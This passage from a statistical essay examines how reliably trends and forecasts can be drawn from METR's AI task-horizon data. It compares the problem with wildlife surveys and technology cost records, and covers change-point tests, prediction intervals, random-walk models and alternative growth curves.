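Autocorrelation and a change of slope are also hard to tell apart in the most recent misses. From GPT-4o to o3, the misses rise from 0.91 doublings below the long-run line to 0.82 above it, with only one small reversal. Seven models in a row could drift like this because developers build on similar methods, or because growth became faster. Cohn and Lins (2005) describe the same problem in records of river flow and temperature. Scientists usually agree on the size of an observed trend, but its statistical significance depends on what they assume about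 the process that produces the noise.

### Counting animals and skipping surveys

Wildlife biologists have far fewer data points than ozone researchers, often only one a year. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, starts from the same condition, that the slope must exceed its standard error by a multiple that depends on the desired power. For a population that grows at a rate $r$ between evenly spaced surveys, this gives approximately

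$$r^2 n^3 \ge 12\,\mathrm{CV}^2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of surveys and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of a count divided by its average. The terms $z_{\alpha/2}$ and $z_\beta$ are 1.96 and 0.84 for a test at the 5% level with 80% power.

The main example is the sea otter population of central California. Seven repeated flights in the winter of 1981–82 gave a coefficient of variation of 0.13 for a single count. One flight a year for five years would have a 72% chance of detecting growth of 10% a year, and two flights a year would have a 95% chance. But if the population grew by 30% over the whole period, one flight a year would have only a 40% chance of detecting it. A manager who saw no significant trend could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the population was stable.

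Gerrodette also calculated the cost of surveying less often. With two flights per survey, growth of 5% a year and a target of 95% power, the results are:

| Years between surveys | Surveys needed | Years until detection | Total growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 41% |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 48% |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 55% |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 63% |

Flying surveys every third year halves the number of flights and delays detection by only two years. The span of the series explains this, since the population can change more between surveys that are further apart. A delay may still harm an endangered species, whose numbers can fall far before anyone notices.

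The rows with few surveys overstate the chance of detecting a trend because the calculation uses the normal distribution. With Student's t for three surveys, the chance in the last row falls from 95% to about 25%. An AI evaluator who skips most releases loses little information about a steady slope at first, but soon has too few points to estimate the scatter.

The calculation also assumes that surveys are evenly spaced. Gerrodette found that small departures from even spacing have little effect on power, but warned that clustering surveys near one end could change it considerably. METR's frontier models are clustered near one end, so analysts should use the models' actual dates instead of a formula for even spacing.

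Repeated flights in one winter measure only counting error, but the actual population also varies from year to year. *Statistical power for detecting trends with applications to seabird monitoring* (2003) found that variation within years and unexplained variation between years contributed about equally to the scatter of seabird counts. An analyst who measured only the variation within years would underestimate the noise by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and, by Weatherhead's formula, the required time by a fifth. METR's bootstrap similarly leaves out real scatter about the trend.

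### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Kwa and colleagues recommended a change-point test to find out whether growth had become faster. The test checks whether a line with a bend fits significantly better than a straight one. The seven frontier models in their fit for 2024 and 2025 have a date spread of only 0.69 squared years. If these models scatter as much as the whole series does, the standard error of their slope is 0.68 doublings a year, and the smallest detectable difference from the long-run slope is about 1.9 doublings a year. The estimated difference is 1.4 doublings a year, so a fit to these seven models could easily have missed a real acceleration of that size.

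They also reported that o3 lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the trend had not changed. A simple check based on the scatter of the eleven earlier models gives weaker evidence. The line through those models predicts a horizon of about 48 minutes at o3's release date. The paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 2.3 times as long and has a p-value of about 0.06. Even a p-value of 0.006 is weaker evidence if o3 attracted attention because it stood out. With twelve independent models and no change in the trend, there is a 7% chance that at least one has a p-value that low.

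METR's later fits cover more time. On the new suite, the slope since 2023 exceeds the slope since 2019 by 0.93 doublings a year, slightly more than the smallest detectable difference of 0.8. But adding real scatter of 0.5 doublings, as assumed earlier, raises the standard error from 0.29 to 0.35 and the smallest detectable difference to about 1.0. The difference on the old suite was only 0.35 doublings a year, so the result also depends on the change of tasks.

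Comparing these two slopes is a weak test in any case. Both fits include the recent models, and the one since 2023 also includes a year before the supposed change. The published horizons and release dates allow a more direct test, although this calculation is not METR's. It fits two connected straight lines with a bend on 1 January 2024 to the record-setting models of the old suite:

| Models | Doubling time before 2024 | Doubling time after | Change in slope (doublings a year) | 95% interval | p-value |
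|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, up to April 2025 | 231 days | 143 days | +0.97 | −0.03 to 1.98 | 0.06 |
| Seventeen, up to November 2025 | 231 days | 143 days | +0.98 | 0.47 to 1.49 | 0.001 |

With the models available to Kwa and colleagues, the evidence for an acceleration falls just short of the usual threshold. Adding five models halves the width of the interval and barely changes the estimate. This is consistent with the detection-time calculation above, in which an acceleration of this size becomes detectable in the second half of 2025.

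The choice of 2024 came from looking at the data, so a fair test has to allow for that. Among the twelve models, a bend in July 2024 fits better, with a p-value of 0.02, but the best of many possible dates will often look significant by chance. Correcting for a search from early 2023 to early 2025 raises the p-value to about 0.07. With all seventeen models, the corrected p-value remains below 0.01.

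These p-values leave out errors that several models share because they attempted the same items. Judging from METR's interval since 2023 on the old suite, these errors contribute a standard error of about 0.28. Combining that in quadrature with the 0.24 from the scatter gives 0.37, though this counts some of the error twice. The estimated change is then 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still significant but much less certain than the table suggests.

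An estimate this close to the limit of detection may well be exaggerated. If the true change were half a doubling a year, estimates with this standard error would be significant only 27% of the time, and the significant ones would average 0.95, close to the value in the table. But the estimate did not shrink when the five later models were added, though it probably would have if it were mostly due to luck.

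The test also cannot show that faster growth will continue. Kwa and colleagues suggest that recent gains could come from training models to take many actions in sequence. Such training could give a single boost, after which growth slows again. A straight line with one upward jump, starting with o1 in December 2024, fits the seventeen models almost as well as the line with a bend. The jump is about one doubling, and the doubling time is 216 days both before and after it. The typical error is 0.45 doublings with the jump and 0.41 with the bend, too small a difference to choose between them.

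METR's fit since 2024 gives a much shorter doubling time of 89 days, without an uncertainty interval. Part of the difference arises because the line starts with GPT-4o, which lies well below the long-run trend, and a low first point makes a short line steeper. The connected lines in the test above have to meet in January 2024, so one weak model at the start has less influence on the slope.

### A price index that depends on its window

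Prices for AI services show how little a short window of data can establish. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast prices have fallen for a given level of capability. Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores, then regressed listed prices on capability and month. The monthly terms show how prices changed for equally capable models. The regression covers a moving window of months, and each new window adds one monthly change to the price index.

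For the price of a completed task, the result depends on the window's length:

| Window | Period covered | Annual change in log price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13 months | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The first estimate means prices more than double in a year, and the second that they fall by 38%. Adjusted for capability, prices rise faster than an index that follows the prices of the same models over time when the window is shorter, and fall faster when it is longer. The two results do not contradict each other, because both intervals include zero. They also cover different periods, because a longer window needs more months of data before it produces its first change.

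The 7-month series has a standard error of about 0.49, calculated from the width of its interval. Its smallest detectable change is 1.4, so prices would have to rise or fall about fourfold in a year for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Zhu concludes that the data do not establish a fall in the price per task and withdraws the per-task result in the paper's first version.

The price per token, a short unit of text, gives a clearer result. It falls by about 40% a year, which is 0.51 in log price, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.89. But February and September 2025, when important new models entered the market, account for half of the total change. Starting the series one month later, in February 2025, reduces the rate to 0.43. From January to July 2026, the index does not fall.

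The first version reported a faster annual fall of 0.73 because it ended in August 2026, the only month with prices from a different source. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so the apparent fall that month came from the change of source. Zhu's annual rate is the total change divided by the elapsed time, so the total includes all of any false jump in the last month.

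More months of the same data would not solve the problem with the price per task. Zhu's source measured how many tokens each model uses per task only once, in July or August 2026, and the study applied that number to all earlier months. The index therefore cannot show whether a model's token use per task changed over time.

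## From an uncertain slope to a forecast

A forecast extends the trend line beyond the last tested model. Even if progress continues at the same pace, the forecast can be wrong because individual models scatter around the line, the whole line may be too high or too low, and its slope may be wrong. Only the slope error grows with the length of the forecast.

### The prediction interval

For a future model released at date $D_0$, the fitted line gives a log horizon of $\hat y_0=\bar y+b(D_0-\bar D)$, where $\bar y$ is the mean log horizon of the tested models. The prediction interval is

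$$\hat y_0 \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(D_0-\bar D)^2}{S}}$$

where $s$ is the residual standard deviation, $S$ the date spread and $t$ the multiplier from Student's distribution. The 1 under the root is the new model's own scatter. The $1/n$ is the uncertainty in the line's level at the mean date. The last term comes from the slope, whose standard error $s/\sqrt S$ moves the line by that amount for every year of distance from the mean date. The three variances add up because the errors behind them are unrelated.

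Without the 1, the formula gives a confidence interval for the line itself. With enough models, that interval can become as narrow as we like, but the prediction interval never gets narrower than the scatter of individual models.

The slope contributes as much variance as the new scatter when the forecast date is $\sqrt S$ years from the mean date. For the twelve frontier models from GPT-2 to o3 that is 6.6 years, which means early 2030. For the nine models from GPT-4 onwards it is 1.9 years, or May 2026. The two fits therefore give very different intervals for a frontier model released on 1 January 2028:

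| | Twelve models, from 2019 | Nine models, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted horizon | 24 hours | 38 hours |
| Share of variance from new scatter | 65% | 22% |
| Share from the level | 5% | 2% |
| Share from the slope | 30% | 76% |
| 95% prediction interval | 8 to 72 hours | 7 to 220 hours |

For January 2031, the slope's share rises to 54% with twelve models and 92% with nine.

Later models provide a first check. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, seven months after o3, and METR estimated its horizon on the original suite at 4 hours 49 minutes. The twelve-model line predicts just under 2 hours, with a 95% upper limit almost exactly at the measured value. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a measured horizon of 12 hours, well above the upper limit of 6 hours from the twelve-model line and also above the nine-model line's limit of 9 hours. The change of suite explains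 little of this gap, since it raised o3's horizon by only about a quarter. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower the measured value to about 7.5 hours, which is inside the nine-model interval but still outside the twelve-model one. The narrower interval from the longer series is valid only if growth has followed one line since 2019, because the formula doesn't allow for a change in the trend.

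### When the line reaches a threshold

Forecasters often ask when AI will reach a given level $y^*$, such as tasks that take a person one month. The best estimate is $\bar D+(y^*-\bar y)/b$. The interval consists of all dates whose prediction interval contains $y^*$. With $x$ as the distance from the mean date, its two ends solve

$$(y^*-\bar y-b\,x)^2=t^2s^2\left(1+\frac1n+\frac{x^2}{S}\right)$$

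For a working month of 167 hours, the results are:

| Models | Best estimate | 95% interval | Before the estimate | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, from 2019 | July 2029 | August 2028 to August 2030 | 11 months | 13 months |
| Nine, from 2023 | February 2029 | November 2027 to June 2031 | 15 months | 28 months |

The intervals extend further after the estimated date than before it because the waiting time is a distance divided by a slope. At the mean date of the nine models, the line is 8.8 doublings below one month. At the estimated pace of 1.93 doublings a year, covering that distance takes 4.6 years. The ends of the slope's 95% interval, 1.30 and 2.57, are equally far from the estimate, but the slower pace adds 2.2 years to the wait while the faster one shortens it by only 1.1.

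If the interval for the slope includes zero, the forecast has no latest date, because the data are compatible with a line that never reaches the threshold. METR's refit to private tasks came close to this, with an 80% interval for the date that ran from 2026 to 2047.

The same division explains why an error in the slope matters more than one in the level. In the o1 example from Kwa and colleagues, halving the horizon delays the one-month date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. For a threshold of 125 working years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, halving the horizon still causes a delay of 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time causes one of 11 years because 18.6 doublings remain.

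### METR's forecast for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues chose one month for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued in an earlier essay that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month for a task would surpass people at work such as writing large applications or founding companies. Second, new employees finish their initial training and start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might acquire the context it needs as a person does.

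They then varied one source of error at a time and recalculated the date 10,000 times for each. In separate runs, they redrew the tasks, the attempts at each task, and the models. In another, they switched the weighting of task families on and off and changed a setting that restrains the logistic fit. In the last, they multiplied the human times by random errors. Separate runs show which part of the data a forecast depends on, which a single combined interval would hide. Only redrawing the models tests the influence of single releases. When an analyst draws twelve models with replacement, GPT-2 is missing from 35% of the draws, and the slope then depends heavily on GPT-3.

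The resulting 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. (The paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end, but its stated width of about two years fits mid-2030.) The formula above gives a similar central date and an 80% interval from about January 2029 to March 2030. This interval is narrower because the formula leaves out task errors that tilt the whole line. If growth continued at the pace of 2024 and 2025, half of the probability would fall in 2027 or even late 2026.

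Kwa and colleagues wrote that most of their uncertainty came from two things the calculation leaves out. One is whether results on their tasks carry over to real work. A program scores every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, and few penalize a single mistake. If the results overstate AI's ability at real work, correcting for this might only lower the trend line, which would delay the forecast date by a fixed amount. The error would matter far more if AI improved more slowly at realistic work than at test tasks.

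The trend itself could also change. Developers increased the computing power used to train leading models at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025, and may not be able to repeat this within five years, which could slow growth. Growth could instead speed up if AI takes over part of AI research. And an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so a path to such a system must eventually rise faster than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues discussed these possibilities but did not assign probabilities to them. They also declined to fit curves with more parameters, since the straight line already explained at least 96% of the variance and a curve fitted to only twelve models could easily show a spurious bend.

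The interval is therefore for the date at which a straight line fitted to these tasks reaches one month. A forecast of when AI will do month-long autonomous work needs a much wider interval.

### Resampling models instead of tasks

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) made nearly the opposite choice of what to resample in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies could use AI agents to build software they now buy. They fitted a line to METR's newer horizons, omitting models with horizons above 16 hours, and resampled the models 10,000 times while leaving the tasks fixed.

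| Period of the fit | One working week (40 hours) | One working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | November 2027 | November 2028 |

For the September 2027 date, their interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile runs from April 2027 to February 2028, entirely before the 80% interval METR gave in 2025. Their date from the longer trend falls inside METR's interval, so changing the period used for the fit moves the forecast by more than the width of their own ten-month interval.

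Malo and colleagues state that their bands show variation across the selected models but not the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. Their doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. METR's interval for nearly the same trend, from resampling tasks and attempts, is 107 to 161 days. The intervals measure different errors that happen to be of similar size, so their similarity doesn't mean that one confirms the other. In doublings a year, the standard errors are about 0.31 and 0.29. If the errors were independent, the combined standard error would be 0.42, and the interval for the doubling time would run from about 100 to 183 days. This somewhat overstates the total, since resampling models also captures item errors specific to each model. Even so, a forecaster who treats either published interval as complete leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

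The redrawn lines also leave out how far the next model might fall above or below the trend. They show when the trend may reach a month, but the first model at that level could come earlier or later.

Malo and colleagues then tested the method on past data by fitting the trend to frontier models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025 and comparing it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, and the median model exceeded its prediction by a factor of 3.6, or 1.85 doublings. If each model had been equally likely to fall on either side of the true line, the probability of all eight falling above it would be 1 in 256. But all eight predictions came from one fitted line, so a single error in its slope could produce all eight misses. The test is strong evidence that the old line was too low for 2025 and 2026, but it is only one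 trial of the forecasting method.

### Errors that accumulate

Forecasters need many trials to learn how often such intervals contain the truth, and one series of AI models cannot provide them. Researchers who study technology costs have pooled many series. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses cost records for products including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer to test two ways of turning a steady trend into a forecast.

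The fixed line treats each year's departure as temporary. If a cost is unusually low this year, the method still expects next year's cost to be near the old line. A random walk with drift treats the departure as permanent:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The forecast starts from the latest value instead of the line, and every future shock adds to its error.

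An analyst estimates the drift from $m$ yearly changes. All the values in between cancel, so the estimate is just the last value minus the first, divided by $m$, and its variance is $K^2/m$. A forecast $\tau$ years ahead multiplies the drift error by $\tau$ and collects $\tau$ new shocks. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term remains even if the analyst knows the drift exactly. The second grows with the square of the forecast distance and shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast distance equals the length of the record. With five years of data, a five-year forecast has a variance of $10K^2$. An unlimited record would halve that variance and reduce the typical error by 29%. Since the analyst also has to estimate $K$, the errors follow Student's t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

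Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. For each past year of a record, they estimated the drift and $K$ from only the five latest yearly changes, then forecast all later years up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. They divided each error by the estimated $K$ so that they could compare errors for volatile and steady technologies. Forecasts for the same technology overlap, so their errors are not independent. To account for this, they simulated the entire data set and forecasting procedure many times and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

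Forecast errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as those of a random walk with independent shocks. The intervals fitted well after Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year. They set that part to 0.63, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between successive yearly changes and multiplies the long-run variance by about 1.9. Longer records reduced the errors about as much as the formula predicts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests old data remained useful.

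The method might be less well calibrated for a new forecast than it looks in this test, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond estimated the value of 0.63 from the forecast errors themselves, although this single number had to fit errors at twenty forecast distances. Averaging estimates from the individual records gave only 0.25, which the tests rejected. Second, and perhaps more important, they started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant. A forecaster partway through those records could not have known which ones to remove. The hindcasts therefore show how well the method works for technologies that did go on improving.

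The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10% a year, $K$ was 0.15 and the record had 33 yearly changes. Over the 17 years from the last data in 2013 to 2030, the expected fall in log price was 1.7, and the formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.03. The probability that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 was therefore about 5%, even though their price had fallen more than 2,000-fold since the 1950s.

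A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), used the same hindcasting procedure for forecasts based on cumulative production, the total amount of a product made to date. It assumed that future production was known in advance. A real forecast would have to predict production too, just as a forecast of AI capability based on computing power would have to predict future computing power.

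### A fixed line or a random walk for AI

The random walk gives much wider intervals for AI. With unevenly spaced releases, an analyst can estimate $K$ by dividing each squared departure from the average growth by the time between two models. For the twelve models from GPT-2 to o3, the result is between about 0.8 and 1.2 doublings in a year. It depends mainly on how one treats GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 38 days apart with horizons that differ by a factor of two. With $K$ at 0.9, the forecasts compare as follows:

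| | Fixed line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the growth rate (doublings a year) | 0.085 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval for a model in January 2028 | 8 to 72 hours | 3 to 740 hours |
| 95% interval for reaching one month | August 2028 to August 2030 | early 2027 to early 2034 |

The growth rate is so uncertain because, under a random walk, the models between GPT-2 and o3 add no information about the drift beyond what those two provide. Only a longer record would reduce the uncertainty, so testing twice as many models from the same period would not help.

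AI has not been unusually erratic for a technology improving this fast. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, and that $K$ is roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement for the fast ones. For METR's horizons, the ratio is about a half, close to the values for transistors and hard disks.

Which assumption is better depends on what caused the departure from the line. An error in measuring one model does not carry over to the next, so the fixed line handles it correctly. Under the random walk, the error would persist in all later values and would also be counted as real volatility, as the pair of models 38 days apart shows. The random walk is better suited to a gain from a new training method, because developers keep the method and build on it, so later models start from the higher level.

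METR's series contains both kinds of departure. Among the first twelve models, the correlation between successive misses is near zero, which fits a fixed line, though the estimate is very imprecise. The later models fit a random walk better. o3 was 0.82 doublings above the long-run line, and seven months later Claude Opus 4.5 was still above it, by 1.37 doublings. A random walk that starts from o3 gives an upper limit of about 16 hours for February 2026, above the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

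Measurement error is a large part of the uncertainty in a forecast of a few months, so an average over several models is a safer starting point than the latest model alone. Lasting changes in research and investment matter more in a forecast of several years, so the random walk is the better default. The most realistic approach assumes that true capability follows a random walk and that each measured horizon adds temporary error. Twelve models are too few to estimate precisely how much of the variation comes from each source, so a forecaster should try several splits and report how much the forecast date changes.

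### Curves that agree on the past

Both methods assume a constant average growth rate. Jonas Moss dropped this assumption in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the Bayesian reanalysis of the data since 2023. Moss estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, and let ability follow one of four curves. A straight line meant exponential growth in horizons, a quadratic curve allowed growth to accelerate, a power law allowed it to accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levelled off.

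The four curves predicted left-out results about equally well. Their forecasts for 50% success were:

| Curve | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
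| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The saturating curve almost never reached either threshold. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data barely changed the assumed range of dates, so they contained almost no information about whether such a date exists or when it would be.

The mean dates for the one-month threshold are at most ten months apart, and their intervals overlap widely. For the 125-year threshold, the straight line and the quadratic give mean dates 31 months apart, and each mean lies outside the other's interval. If a forecaster gives the three curves in the table equal weight, the choice of curve accounts for about half of the variance in the date for the one-month threshold and about 60% for the 125-year threshold. This calculation leaves out the saturating curve, which would add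 the possibility that AI never reaches the threshold.

A small bend in the trend can cause such differences. A quadratic that roughly reproduces Moss's mean dates differs from a straight line by about 0.3 doublings over the period of the data, which is less than a single model's typical distance from the trend. Five years from the middle of the data, the quadratic is about six doublings ahead of the line, a factor of more than 60. No feasible number of additional tasks would reveal a bend this small as long as real scatter between models hides it. Several more years of models would reveal it, because the gap between the quadratic and the line grows with the square of the time from the middle of the data.

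Moss considers the intervals too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of prior, which is what a Bayesian analyst assumes about a quantity before seeing the data. When the data cannot distinguish between curves, the forecast mostly reflects how likely the analyst initially thought each one was.

METR replied that the data since 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a slight acceleration. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data. The differences in predictive score, already small, shrank from at most 6 points to at most about 3, so adding the early models did not clearly favour either shape. Moss still preferred to forecast from the newer data alone because the early models add a kink.

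Moss thought two straight lines joined at a bend looked better by eye, but left them out of the refit because the computations were slow. Fitting a bend would still leave the trend's shape uncertain, because a single upward jump fits METR's original suite about as well and implies slower growth from now on.

Raising the required success rate shifts the forecast much more predictably. If AI has to succeed on 80% of randomly chosen tasks of a given length, Moss's straight line reaches one month in October 2030 and 125 years in August 2034. Both dates are 25 months later than for 50% success, because the stricter standard lowers the line without changing its slope. The size of this delay is disputed. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, while Moss estimated about 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR suspected that Moss's analysis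 counted errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which would make the 80% horizon too short and the delay too long.
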